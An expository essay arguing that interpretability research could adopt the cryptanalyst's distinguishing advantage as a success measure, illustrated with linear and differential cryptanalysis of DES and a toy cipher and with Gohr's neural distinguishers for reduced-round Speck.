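# Cryptanalytic distinguishers as a success criterion for understanding neural networks

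## Ciphers, neural networks and the distinguishing game

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers. The first success against a new cipher is often a test that tells it from a random function slightly more often than chance, found long before anyone can recover the secret key. Such a test is called a distinguisher, an algorithm that receives one of two kinds of object and guesses which kind it received. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, has no comparable first step, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an explanation of a network, or a tool for finding explanations, has succeeded. They could borrow the criterion from cryptanalysis and count a method or an explanation as progress if it helps to tell a trained network from a random function, or from something else, such as a network with random weights.

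Complaints about the missing test date back to at least 2020. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) found no clear consensus even on what interpretability means. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied on intuition and appealing pictures, and that its hypotheses often lacked a stated null outcome, the result to expect if a method had found nothing. One of its two case studies was saliency maps, heat maps that mark the parts of an input most relevant to a network's output. Many methods for drawing them gave nearly the same picture after experimenters randomized every weight in the network.

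The newest literature is similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem, since different methods use incompatible metrics. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none passes on all three. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for auditing explanations that includes "sanity checks against null baselines", which is close to the idea of a distinguisher. But this item is pass/fail, so an explanation that barely beats its baseline gets the same mark as one that beats it by a wide margin.

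Nobody seems to have fully set out the distinguishing criterion for interpretability. The closest match is *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which compares a neural network, a function controlled by its weights, to a cipher, a function controlled by its key. However, the paper is about model extraction, where an outsider tries to recover the weights by querying the network, and it explicitly sets aside distinguishing as a measure of success for that purpose. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, also compared keys to weights in *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text*, an article about neural networks that attack ciphers. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a rival goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs.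 The distinguishing criterion therefore has to be assembled from separate publications, and no research community has adopted the result as a standard.

### Ciphers, keys and random functions

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in fixed-length blocks. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), for decades the most widely used example, has 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has 128-bit blocks and a key of at least 128 bits. The input block is called the plaintext and the output block is called the ciphertext. For any one key, the cipher is a permutation, meaning it sends different plaintexts to different ciphertexts, so the receiver can undo it.

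Most block ciphers repeat a fairly simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Each round mixes in a round key derived from the main key. Analysts conventionally assume that the attacker knows every detail of the process except the value of the key (Knudsen, 1999, *Contemporary Block Ciphers*).

The cipher should resemble a random function, one whose output on each input is drawn independently and uniformly. In their textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bellare and Rogaway suggest picturing a box with a table inside. Given a new input, the box picks an output at random, writes it into the table and returns it; given an old input, it looks up the earlier output. For three-bit inputs and two-bit outputs, there are 65,536 possible functions, all equally likely. For 64-bit inputs, the table would be far too large to store, so nobody can use a random function in practice.

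A pseudorandom function is a practical substitute for a random function. It is an efficiently computable keyed function that no efficient distinguisher without the key can tell from a random function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali formalised the notion in 1984. In *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey of three decades of work on the subject, Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition makes sense only while the key stays secret, since anyone who holds the key can compute the function and compare. In interpretability, the analyst normally holds the equivalent of the key.

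Bellare and Rogaway warn that "random" describes how a function was chosen, not the function itself. A random draw is just as likely to produce the function that always returns zero as any other function. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one given function is random, and a distinguisher can only compare two ways of drawing functions. This warning matters even more for neural networks than for ciphers.

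### Neural networks and the tools for reading them

A neural network is also a function, with a large number of adjustable parameters called weights. An input passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and outputs the results, which are called activations. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, makes the usual distinction between a network's architecture, which is its layout, and the parameter settings that fill it in. The weights start out random (random initialisation), and training then adjusts them bit by bit until the network does its task well. A randomised network has the same architecture as the trained one but weights drawn at random, so it is roughly what the trained network was before training.

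Interpretability researchers usually work in the known-weights setting, where they can read every parameter and record every activation, but they lack an account of what the numbers do. Sun and Toneva describe mechanistic interpretability as the search for a succinct algorithmic process that explains a model's decisions on a task. One of the more basic tools is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as combinations of a few learned features, in the hope that a person can name each feature.

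In this literature, a circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Complexity theorists use the same word for any arrangement of logic gates, and some of the relevant conjectures are about circuits in that sense. Researchers can also explain a model without referring to its parts, by offering a simpler function called a surrogate. One can judge a surrogate by how closely its outputs match the model's.

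### The game

Cryptographers define distinguishing as a game. A referee secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee draws the object under study, such as a cipher with a random key. On tails, the referee draws the reference, such as a random function. The distinguisher, D, may query whatever was drawn up to a fixed number of times, sending an input and receiving the output each time, and may compute for a fixed length of time. D must then answer "object" or "reference". Bellare and Rogaway compare D to a person in a closed room with a terminal, typing questions to a computer outside and trying to work out which of two worlds the room is in.

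The score is D's advantage:

advantage = Pr[D answers "object" | object] − Pr[D answers "object" | reference]

The first term is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. A distinguisher that always answers "object" has true and false positive rates of 1, so its advantage is zero. One that ignores its input and tosses a coin also scores zero. A perfect distinguisher scores 1. If the difference is negative, D has found a real pattern but its answers are the wrong way round, and reversing them makes the difference positive. Knudsen takes the absolute value instead.

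An early cipher called Madryga illustrates how to calculate the advantage. Eli Biham discovered that its round function preserves a block's parity, which is whether the block contains an even or odd number of ones. Since every round preserves parity, the whole cipher does too, whatever the key. Wagner, in *Towards a unifying view of block cipher cryptanalysis*, turns this into a distinguisher that checks whether a single plaintext and its ciphertext have the same parity. They always do with Madryga, but only half the time with a random permutation, so the advantage is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

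Because the coin is fair, advantage and accuracy carry the same information. D is right when it answers "object" on heads or "reference" on tails, so

accuracy = ½ × (true positive rate) + ½ × (1 − false positive rate) = ½ + ½ × advantage

and therefore advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1. The Madryga test is right 75% of the time, which gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, as before. The conversion breaks down when the two cases are not equally common. If nine draws in ten come from the reference, a distinguisher that always answers "reference" has an accuracy of 90% and an advantage of zero. This is a good reason to report the advantage.

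*Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) describes deciding which of two distributions produced a set of samples as a test of two hypotheses. If the reference is the null hypothesis, the false positive rate is the test's significance level, the true positive rate is its power, and the advantage is power minus significance level. A test at the conventional 5% level has an advantage of 0.75 if its power is 80%, but only 0.01 if its power is 6%, even though the weaker test can still produce a "significant" result by chance.

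A statistical study usually fixes one test in advance, whereas cryptographers define a cipher's security by the largest advantage that any distinguisher can reach within a budget. As Bellare and Rogaway emphasise, this definition limits the distinguisher's resources but not its strategy. A single distinguisher with a clear advantage is therefore enough to show that the object and the reference differ, but one that fails doesn't show that they are indistinguishable, because a better one may later succeed with the same number of queries.

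### What a small advantage costs

Real distinguishers often start with a far smaller advantage than the one against Madryga, and the number of samples needed to reach a confident answer follows a simple rule. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads with probability 0.51. The second coin's bias is 0.01, the difference between that probability and one half. After one toss, the best strategy is to answer "biased" if the coin lands heads. This has a true positive rate of 0.51 and a false positive rate of 0.50, so the advantage is the difference, 0.01.

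D's error rate falls slowly as the number of tosses grows. In 10,000 tosses, the fair coin gives about 5,000 heads and the biased coin about 5,100, with a standard deviation of about 50 for either coin. If D guesses "biased" when the count is above 5,050, it is wrong about 16% of the time for either coin, because each expected count is one standard deviation from that threshold. The same calculation gives the following figures for other numbers of tosses.

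| Tosses | Heads, fair coin | Heads, biased coin | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 50 ± 5 | 51 ± 5 | about 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 ± 50 | 5,100 ± 50 | about 0.68 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 ± 100 | 20,400 ± 100 | about 0.95 |

With n tosses and a bias of e, the expected gap between the two counts is n × e, while the standard deviation is about half the square root of n. The gap reaches two standard deviations when n is 1/e², which is 10,000 here. A bias of 0.001 would require a million tosses, and each halving of the bias quadruples the number needed.

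Wagner gives the same rule for ciphers. If the best distinguisher with one query has advantage e, then q queries can raise it to at most q × e. In practice the advantage often grows only with the square root of q, so on the order of 1/e² queries are necessary and sufficient. Wagner also warns that the rule has many important exceptions. One is that something the reference never does takes far fewer queries to detect than a slight shift in something it does all the time. Suppose a third coin lands on its edge once in a hundred tosses, while an ordinary coin never does. The advantage after one toss is again 0.01, but a single landing on the edge identifies the coin, so 100 tosses already give an advantage of about 0.63.

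The rule also assumes that the samples are independent, and these are easy to miscount with neural networks. Ten thousand inputs to one trained network give ten thousand samples of that network's behaviour, but only one sample of what training produces. If the claim is that trained networks in general differ from randomised ones, n is the number of networks, and each requires a training run.

### From a distinguisher to the key

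Knudsen ranks the possible breaks of a cipher by how much the attacker gains. From the weakest to the strongest they are:

| Break | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing algorithm | Tells the cipher from a randomly chosen permutation |
| Information deduction | Learns something new about the key or the messages |
| Instance deduction | Finds the plaintext of an intercepted ciphertext, or the reverse |
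| Global deduction | Finds an algorithm that does the cipher's work without the key |
| Total break | Finds the key |

An attacker who can do one of these things can also do everything above it in the table. The boundaries vary slightly between authors. In a journal paper, for example, Jakobsen and Knudsen define instance deduction as finding an algorithm that correctly encrypts some subset of all plaintexts, which makes it a partial version of global deduction.

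Bellare and Rogaway prove that key recovery, at the top of the table, implies distinguishing, at the bottom. An attacker with a procedure that finds keys can run it on the unknown function and use the key it returns to predict the function's output on an input not yet tried. The prediction is correct if the function is the cipher and the key is right, but if the function is random with L-bit outputs, the prediction is correct only by luck, with probability 1/2^L. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore at least the chance of finding the key minus 1/2^L, and it needs only one more query and one more computation of the cipher than the key-finding procedure.

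Being able to distinguish a cipher from a random permutation does not imply being able to recover its key. One counterexample is a "cipher" that returns every block unchanged, whatever the key. Nobody can recover the key, because the outputs don't depend on it, yet a single query distinguishes the cipher from a random permutation almost with certainty. This is a problem for interpretability, because someone could have a near-perfect distinguisher and still know nothing about the hidden parameters.

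Prediction lies between distinguishing and key recovery in difficulty. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that any learning algorithm that predicts a keyed function on new inputs yields a distinguisher, which checks the predictions against the actual outputs. They add that the converse does not hold in general, since a distinguisher may detect that outputs are not random without being able to predict any of them.

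Cryptanalysts care so much about distinguishing attacks, the weakest break on the list, partly because of experience. Wagner writes that once someone has a distinguishing attack, a key-recovery attack usually follows soon, and that finding the distinguisher is the hard part. An attacker who knows a pattern that survives all rounds but the last can guess the last round key, undo that round and check whether the pattern appears, which it usually does only if the guess is correct. Resistance to distinguishing was also a criterion in the design of AES, according to Bogdanov and Rosen. Bellare and Rogaway hold that users should look for a replacement as soon as a cipher can be distinguished from random, even if the key is still safe.

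Decades of broken ciphers support the expectation that a distinguisher will lead to a stronger attack, but that experience doesn't transfer to interpretability. Whether telling a trained network from a random one leads to an understanding of its mechanism is an open empirical question. Knudsen's ranking of breaks doesn't carry over cleanly either. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* treats recovering the weights as the only break worth having, which is reasonable for an outsider who wants to copy a model. An interpretability researcher already has the weights, so by Knudsen's ranking the break is total before the work starts, even though the researcher still doesn't understand the network.

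### The object, the reference and the budget

A cipher's specification settles most of the rules of the game, but for neural networks somebody has to choose them, starting with the object to be distinguished. With a cipher, the referee draws a fresh key each time, so D cannot rely on any one key and has to exploit the design that all keys share. The closest equivalent for a neural network would be a fresh training run each time, with the same architecture and data but a new random initialisation. Interpretability researchers, though, usually want to understand one particular model. If the object is that single model and D may depend on it, D can win by storing the model's answers to a few inputs and checking for them, which explains nothing about the model. The object could also be the network's activations, or the output of an interpretability method, such as the list of features that a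 sparse autoencoder finds, rather than the network's input-output behaviour.

The choice of reference matters just as much. A block cipher never sends two plaintexts to the same ciphertext, but a random function eventually does. Any cipher with 64-bit blocks can therefore be distinguished from a random function after about 2³² (four billion) queries, however well it is designed. The same test gives no advantage against a random permutation. A random function is a very weak reference for a neural network. An image classifier usually gives two nearly identical photographs the same label, which is enough to set it apart. Finding such a regularity in a cipher is an achievement because designers work hard to remove them all, but nobody builds ordinary networks that way. A randomised network is a stricter reference because it shares the architecture and its regularities, so any remaining difference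 must come from the weights. If the reference is an explanation of the model, such as a surrogate, the scoring is reversed, because a better explanation leaves any distinguisher a smaller advantage.

The third choice is what D may see and how many resources it may use. Cryptanalysts distinguish between attackers who only observe ciphertexts, those who also know the plaintexts, and those who can choose each plaintext after seeing the earlier answers. For neural networks the range of access is even wider, and can include sampled outputs, chosen inputs, recorded activations and the full set of weights. Knudsen measures an attack by the data, computing time and storage it needs, and as a rule of thumb takes the largest of the three. Without such limits no cipher would be secure, because an attacker could try every key. By Bellare and Rogaway's figures, recovering a DES key by exhaustive search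 takes only two known input-output pairs but the work of about 2⁵⁵ encryptions, whereas linear cryptanalysis, which exploits slight biases in the cipher, reduces the work to about 2⁴³ encryptions but needs 2⁴³ pairs. Which attack is better depends on whether computing power or data is scarcer for the attacker. An advantage reported for a neural network therefore needs to be accompanied by the amount of data and computation the distinguisher used, and by whether it could read the weights.

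## Linear and differential cryptanalysis

Linear and differential cryptanalysis are the two classical ways to build a distinguisher for a block cipher. Both date from the early 1990s, and both had DES as their first target. The analyst finds a slight regularity in one small part of the cipher, then works out how such regularities combine from round to round to get a pattern that spans most of the cipher. From the same calculation, the analyst can estimate the pattern's strength, and therefore the distinguisher's advantage, before running it.

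In *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, Heys explains both methods using a toy cipher with 16-bit blocks and four rounds. Each round first mixes in a round key by XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. It then splits the block into four groups of four bits and replaces each group using a fixed lookup table called an S-box. Finally it shuffles the positions of the 16 bits, except in the last round, which mixes in one more key instead. Without the S-boxes, every ciphertext bit would be the XOR of a few plaintext and key bits, and anyone could solve for the key with simple algebra. The cipher's strength therefore depends on the S-boxes, so both methods start by analyzing them.

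### Linear approximations

Madryga's weakness was a parity that every round always preserved. A linear approximation is a looser relation between the parity of some input bits and the parity of some output bits, one that holds noticeably more or less than half the time.

In Heys's S-box, the parity of the second and third input bits equals the parity of the first, third and fourth output bits for 12 of the 16 possible inputs. For example, the input 0000 gives the output 1110, and both parities are even. The relation fails for the input 0111, which gives 1000, because the first parity is even and the second is odd. The relation holds with probability 12/16, so its bias is 12/16 − 1/2 = 1/4. Another relation in the same S-box holds for only 2 of the 16 inputs, so its bias is −3/8. It is even more useful than the first, because the opposite relation holds for the other 14 inputs. A third relation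 holds for exactly 8 inputs, so its bias is zero and it is useless. A linear approximation table lists the result for all 256 combinations of input and output bits.

The analyst doesn't need the key for any of this. Mixing in a key bit either flips a parity for every input or for none, so the key affects only the sign of the bias. The size of the bias depends on the S-box.

To cross several rounds, the analyst chains approximations together so that the output bits of one are the input bits of the next. The bits in the middle then appear twice and cancel, which leaves a relation between plaintext bits and bits several rounds later. Cryptanalysts call such a chain a trail. A trail of two approximations holds when both hold or both fail. If each holds with probability 3/4, independently of the other, the trail holds with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 10/16, so its bias is 1/8. Matsui (1994), in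 *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, proves the general rule, known as the piling-up lemma. For n independent approximations with biases e₁ to eₙ,

combined bias = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

Three independent approximations of bias 1/4 therefore have a combined bias of 4 × 1/64 = 1/16. By the 1/e² rule, a distinguisher needs about 256 samples to detect this bias. In 256 samples, a random function satisfies the relation about 128 times, with a standard deviation of 8. The cipher satisfies it about 144 times or about 112 times, depending on the key. Suppose D answers "cipher" whenever the count is more than 10 away from 128. Its true positive rate is then about 76% and its false positive rate about 19%, for an advantage of about 0.57. The earlier biased-coin example had the same separation between the two counts but a higher advantage, 0.68, because the direction of the coin's bias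 was known.

Each further approximation of bias 1/4 halves the combined bias and quadruples the data needed, so a fourth one raises the requirement to about 1,024 samples. If any approximation has no bias, the combined bias is zero.

Heys's example uses four approximations, one with bias 1/4 and three with bias −1/4, which together span three rounds of the toy cipher. The lemma predicts a combined bias of size 1/32, or 0.03125. Heys encrypted 10,000 plaintexts and measured 0.0336, which agrees with the prediction given a standard error of about 0.005.

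### Differentials

In differential cryptanalysis, the analyst picks two plaintexts that differ in certain bits and asks how the corresponding blocks differ some rounds later. The difference between two blocks is their XOR. Mixing the same key into both blocks doesn't change their difference, and the shuffle moves the differing bits to known positions, so only the S-boxes make the later difference uncertain.

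For an S-box, the transition probability from one difference to another is the fraction of input pairs with the first difference whose outputs have the second. The difference distribution table lists the counts, with a row for each input difference and a column for each output difference. In Heys's S-box, the row for the input difference 1011 is:

| Output difference | 0010 | 0101 | 0111 | 1101 | 1111 | Any other |
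|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count out of 16 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An ideal S-box would have a 1 in every cell of its difference distribution table. No such S-box exists, because swapping the members of a pair doesn't change their difference, so every count is even.

Heys follows one difference through three rounds. The two plaintexts differ in three bits, all of which enter the same S-box. With probability 8/16, only one bit differs after that S-box, and the shuffle carries that bit to an S-box in the second round. The output of the second S-box differs in two bits with probability 6/16, and the shuffle sends these bits to two different S-boxes in the third round.

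| Round | Difference entering | Difference leaving | Probability of this step | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 in one S-box | 0010 | 8/16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0100 in one S-box | 0110 | 6/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 0010 in each of two S-boxes | 0101 in each | 6/16 × 6/16 | 27/1024 |

The final probability is 0.0264, or about 1 in 38. For a random permutation of 16-bit blocks, the chance of any particular difference is about 1 in 65,536. Heys encrypted 5,000 pairs and measured a probability of 0.0244, which is 122 pairs against a predicted 132, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance.

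A differential distinguisher usually needs far less data than a linear one of similar strength because a random permutation rarely produces the expected difference, as with the coin landing on its edge. It needs a small multiple of 1/p pairs, where p is the probability that the cipher produces that difference, instead of a multiple of 1/e². With 100 pairs, three rounds of the toy cipher produce the difference at least once about 93% of the time, and a random permutation does so about 0.15% of the time, so the advantage is about 0.93. However, a differential distinguisher has to choose its plaintexts, whereas a linear one only has to know them.

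### What the two methods achieved on DES

DES has 16 rounds, and for 15 years no published attack on the full cipher beat the 2⁵⁵ encryptions of an exhaustive search. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, described the first attack that did. It relies on a difference between two blocks that reappears every two rounds with probability about 1/234. In each round, DES uses one half of the block to scramble the other. In every second round, the half that feeds the S-boxes contains no difference, so the pattern continues with certainty. Only six of the 13 rounds it must cross are therefore uncertain, and it survives them all with probability (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷. The attack needs 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts. It immediately discards more than 99.9% of the resulting ciphertexts and analyses the remaining 2³⁶ with work equal to about 2³⁷ encryptions.

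An earlier version of the attack had reached 15 rounds. The obvious way to reach 16 was to repeat the two-round pattern once more, but the same arithmetic showed that this would lower the probability to about 1 in 2⁵⁵ and make the attack slower than trying every key. Biham and Shamir instead found a way to cover the additional round without reducing the probability.

Matsui's attack is based on the most biased relation in any of the eight DES S-boxes, which each map six bits to four. In the fifth S-box, one input bit equals the parity of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, a bias of about −0.31. Using this relation twice gives an approximation of three-round DES that holds with probability 0.70. For five rounds, the best approximation holds with probability 0.519. For all 16 rounds, the probability is about 0.50000009, so by the 1/e² rule the attack needs roughly 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion)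 plaintexts.

| Rounds of DES | Differential attack, chosen plaintexts | Linear attack, known plaintexts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2¹⁴ | 2²¹ |
| 12 | 2³¹ | 2³³ |
| 16 | 2⁴⁷ | 2⁴⁷ |

Matsui ran the linear attack on 8 rounds in 40 seconds and on 12 rounds in 50 hours, using a workstation of the time. Both figures for 16 rounds were calculations. The linear attack is more practical than the differential attack because it works with any plaintexts the attacker knows. Matsui soon reduced the data it needed to 2⁴³ plaintext-ciphertext pairs and recovered a full DES key. Junod later implemented the attack in *Linear Cryptanalysis of DES* and found that it took roughly 2³⁹ DES computations on average, about ten times faster than expected.

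The linear attack may have done so well partly because the designers of DES had not prepared for it. According to the lecture notes *Cryptanalysis of Bitblock Ciphers*, IBM and the US National Security Agency already knew about differential cryptanalysis when they designed DES in 1974, but apparently not about linear cryptanalysis. The designers of AES knew about both attacks. Heys describes how they chose an S-box whose largest biases and transition probabilities are small, and arranged the rounds so that any trail must pass through many S-boxes.

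### When the rounds are not independent

The piling-up lemma and the multiplication of transition probabilities both assume independence, but successive rounds of a cipher are not independent, since each works on the output of the one before. The round keys partly justify the assumption. If every round key were random and independent of the others, then for many ciphers the product of the transition probabilities would be the exact probability of a differential trail, averaged over all keys. But real round keys all come from one main key, and an attacker faces a single fixed key rather than an average over keys.

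The assumption can fail badly. Beyne and Rijmen's *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model* gives the example of a function followed by its inverse. The two steps cancel, so any input difference comes out unchanged with probability 1. Suppose the function is Heys's S-box and the input difference is 1011. From the table row above, the S-box changes this difference to 0010 with probability 8/16. If the steps were independent, the inverse would then return it to 1011 with probability 8/16. The routes through the other four possible differences would each have probability 2/16 × 2/16. The sum over all five routes is 80/256, or about 0.31, instead of 1.

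The error in the linear method is different in this example, and the analyst can correct it. The parity of the third and fourth input bits also comes out unchanged every time, so its true bias is 1/2. The strongest trail uses the relation with bias −3/8 once in each direction, and by the piling-up lemma its bias is 2 × (3/8)² ≈ 0.28. Seven weaker trails have the same start and end, each with a bias of 2 × (1/8)² ≈ 0.03. The eight biases add up to exactly 1/2. Beyne and Rijmen point out that, for any fixed key, the bias of a linear relation equals the signed sum of the biases of all its trails, without any assumption of independence.

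A real cipher has far too many trails to add them all up, so analysts usually consider only the strongest. Heys warns that this can make a cipher look safer than it is, because many individually negligible trails can add up to a large bias. Failing to find a strong trail is therefore weak evidence that no distinguisher exists.

The probability of a differential also depends on the key, which is fixed during an attack. Analysts have traditionally assumed that the probability for each key is close to the average over all keys. Under this assumption, an average probability of 0.02 means an attacker needs about 50 pairs to see the difference once. But if the probability is 0.03 for half the keys and 0.01 for the other half, the average is still 0.02, while the attacker needs about 33 pairs for the first half and 100 for the second, or 67 on average. If the probability is zero for some keys, no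 amount of data is enough for those keys. DES shows a similar effect. For a typical fixed key, the differential attack needs about 2⁴⁸·³ chosen plaintexts on average, more than twice the published 2⁴⁷, although the published figure is right if the key changes often during the attack.

Such departures from the average seem to be common. In AES, the probability of a two-round differential trail is either zero or a fixed nonzero value, depending on the key. In *Key Dependency of Differentials*, Heys (2020) ran experiments on a 16-bit toy cipher and a realistic 64-bit one with S-boxes from many published designs. Beyne and Rijmen cite this work as a sign that large deviations are the norm. They developed a way to calculate the probability for a fixed key, which tracks parities of the values along with the differences, and used it to recheck published attacks. They found that the best published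 key-recovery attack on a shortened version of the cipher RECTANGLE doesn't work. Neither do several attacks on shortened versions of KNOT, a candidate in a US government competition for lightweight ciphers, because they rely on trails whose true probability is zero. Most of the attacks they checked on the cipher family Speck work for only some of the keys.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation. For an 8-bit S-box like the one in AES, it uses a table with about four billion entries, so Boura, Derbez and Germon (2025) developed a more compact representation in *Extending the Quasidifferential Framework*. Exact results for single trails are not enough either, since a differential usually combines many trails. Canteaut and Fruchon (2025), in *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours*, show that these trails may all work for the same keys, and so reinforce one another,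 or may work for sets of keys that don't overlap at all. The differential's probability for a fixed key can therefore be even further from the average than the individual trails suggest.

### Predicting the advantage in advance

In spite of these failures, the simple calculation is often accurate, and several of its predictions can be compared directly with experiments.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
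|---|---|---|
| Size of the linear bias, three toy rounds | 0.0313 | 0.0336 |
| Probability of the difference, three toy rounds | 0.0264 | 0.0244 |
| Success of the linear attack on 8-round DES, about 2²⁰ plaintexts | 78.5% | 88% |
| Success of the same attack, about 2²¹ plaintexts | 96.7% | 99% |

The last two rows give success rates for finding the key rather than advantages, but these rates depend on the same bias. Matsui derived the predictions by assuming that wrong key candidates behave independently of each other. He noted that they don't, and the attack did somewhat better than predicted.

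Heys's linear experiment also contradicted part of the theory behind it. The bias appears just before the last round, so measuring it requires undoing that round with the right key bits. In theory, undoing it with the wrong bits should produce nearly random data, with a measured bias of around 0.005, but several wrong guesses gave biases above 0.02. Because there were predictions to compare with the data, Heys could see that the account of the cipher was right about the main effect despite this secondary error.

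The feature of the two methods most worth borrowing for interpretability is that an account of how the cipher works implies a particular advantage for the distinguisher, which anyone can then measure. If the measured advantage is much smaller or much larger than predicted, the account is wrong or incomplete. This is how the attacks on RECTANGLE and KNOT were found to be flawed. They relied on probabilities multiplied together as if the steps were independent, and the true probabilities were different.

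A generic randomness test offers no such check, because it involves no predicted figure that the result could contradict. Someone could encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, then test whether the outputs contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, or whether a compression program can shorten them. If the outputs fail, the cipher isn't random, and the test may even have a larger advantage than a linear distinguisher. But the result doesn't show which S-box is responsible or how many more rounds would fix the problem. An analyst with a linear trail can answer both questions. If the trail consists of three approximations of bias 1/4, another round with one more such approximation should halve the bias. Replacing one of the trail's S-boxes with one for which the relation has no bias should remove the effect, and if any of it remains, another trail must be contributing.

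A correct prediction doesn't prove that the account is right, because two different mechanisms can produce the same bias. A bias of 1/16 could come from combining three approximations of bias 1/4 each or from a single approximation of bias 1/16. The evidence is much stronger if the account also predicts what happens when the analyst changes the S-box or the number of rounds.

A researcher could hold an explanation of a neural network to the same standard. The explanation would have to imply, before anyone runs the test, how well a distinguisher based on it can tell the trained network from the reference. This standard is harder to meet for a network than for a cipher. The S-boxes in the examples above have 16 or 64 possible inputs, so an analyst can tabulate their behaviour completely, but a layer of a large network has far too many possible inputs for that. Random round keys also give analysts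 some reason to treat a cipher's rounds as independent. Independence is harder to defend for a network's layers because training adjusts them all together, although some theoretical work on explaining networks starts by assuming it.

An explanation that makes no numerical prediction can still inspire a successful distinguisher, but the success is weaker evidence for the explanation, because no result would have counted against it. Neural networks that learn to distinguish cipher output from random data start out in much the same position as the generic tests, because their advantage is measured and someone still has to work out where it comes from.

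## The neural distinguishers for Speck and how they were explained

In 2019 Aron Gohr, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trained neural networks to tell the output of a shortened version of the cipher Speck from random data. The networks beat a distinguisher that used a complete table of the cipher's difference probabilities, and nobody could explain how. Other cryptanalysts needed several years to work it out, which makes this the best-documented case of a distinguisher that existed before anyone understood it. It is also convenient for testing interpretability methods, because the cipher's specification is public and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like.

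### Gohr's training task

Gohr used Speck32/64, the smallest member of a cipher family that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. It has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds, which Gohr reduced to between five and eight. Each round splits the block into two 16-bit halves. It rotates the left half by seven positions, adds the right half to it as an integer (dropping any overflow) and XORs the sum with the round key to get the new left half. It then rotates the right half by two positions and XORs it with the new left half to get the new right half. Speck has no S-boxes, and its only nonlinear step is the addition, where a carry can travel from one bit position to the next.

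The network receives a pair of ciphertexts. In half the examples, the two plaintexts differ in one particular bit, and cryptanalysts call these real pairs. In the other half, the plaintexts are unrelated random blocks, so the ciphertexts are unrelated too. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as "real". Gohr trained a network with about 100,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, on ten million pairs.

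The baseline distinguisher used the row of the shortened cipher's difference distribution table for Gohr's chosen input difference. This row gives the probability of each of the roughly four billion possible output differences. The distinguisher outputs "real" if the observed difference has a higher probability in the row than it would have by chance.

| Rounds | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, difference table | Advantage, network | Advantage, difference table |
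|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.858 | 0.822 |
| 6 | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.576 | 0.516 |
| 7 | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.232 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

At five rounds, the network's true positive rate is 0.904 and its false positive rate is 0.046, for an advantage of 0.858. At seven rounds, the rates are 0.533 and 0.301, for an advantage of 0.232, compared with 0.182 for the difference table. By the 1/e² rule, where e is the advantage, the network needs about 19 seven-round pairs for a confident answer and the difference table needs about 30.

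Gohr (2019) called the classical baselines "very strong" in a November talk, *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*. The trained networks and their evaluation script are public in the *deep speck* code repository, so later researchers could study exactly the same networks.

### More than the difference

Benamira, Gerault and colleagues pointed out in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021) that the comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the network sees both ciphertexts in full while the difference table uses only their XOR. When they trained new networks on the XOR alone, accuracy fell to 0.906, 0.754 and 0.583 for five, six and seven rounds, slightly below the difference table's accuracy. The original network's advantage over the difference table therefore had to come from information in the ciphertexts that their XOR leaves out.

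Gohr had already found direct evidence for this with the real-differences experiment, in which the network has to tell real ciphertext pairs from masked real pairs instead of from random pairs. Gerault's *AI VS Cryptanalysts* sets out the two tasks side by side. To mask a pair, the experimenter XORs the same random 32-bit value into both ciphertexts. This preserves the difference between them but randomizes everything else about them, so any distinguisher that looks only at the difference must have an advantage of zero.

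Without retraining for the new task, the networks reached accuracies of 0.707, 0.606, 0.551 and 0.507 on five, six, seven and eight rounds. The five-round accuracy corresponds to an advantage of 0.414, and even the eight-round accuracy is about seven standard errors above chance.

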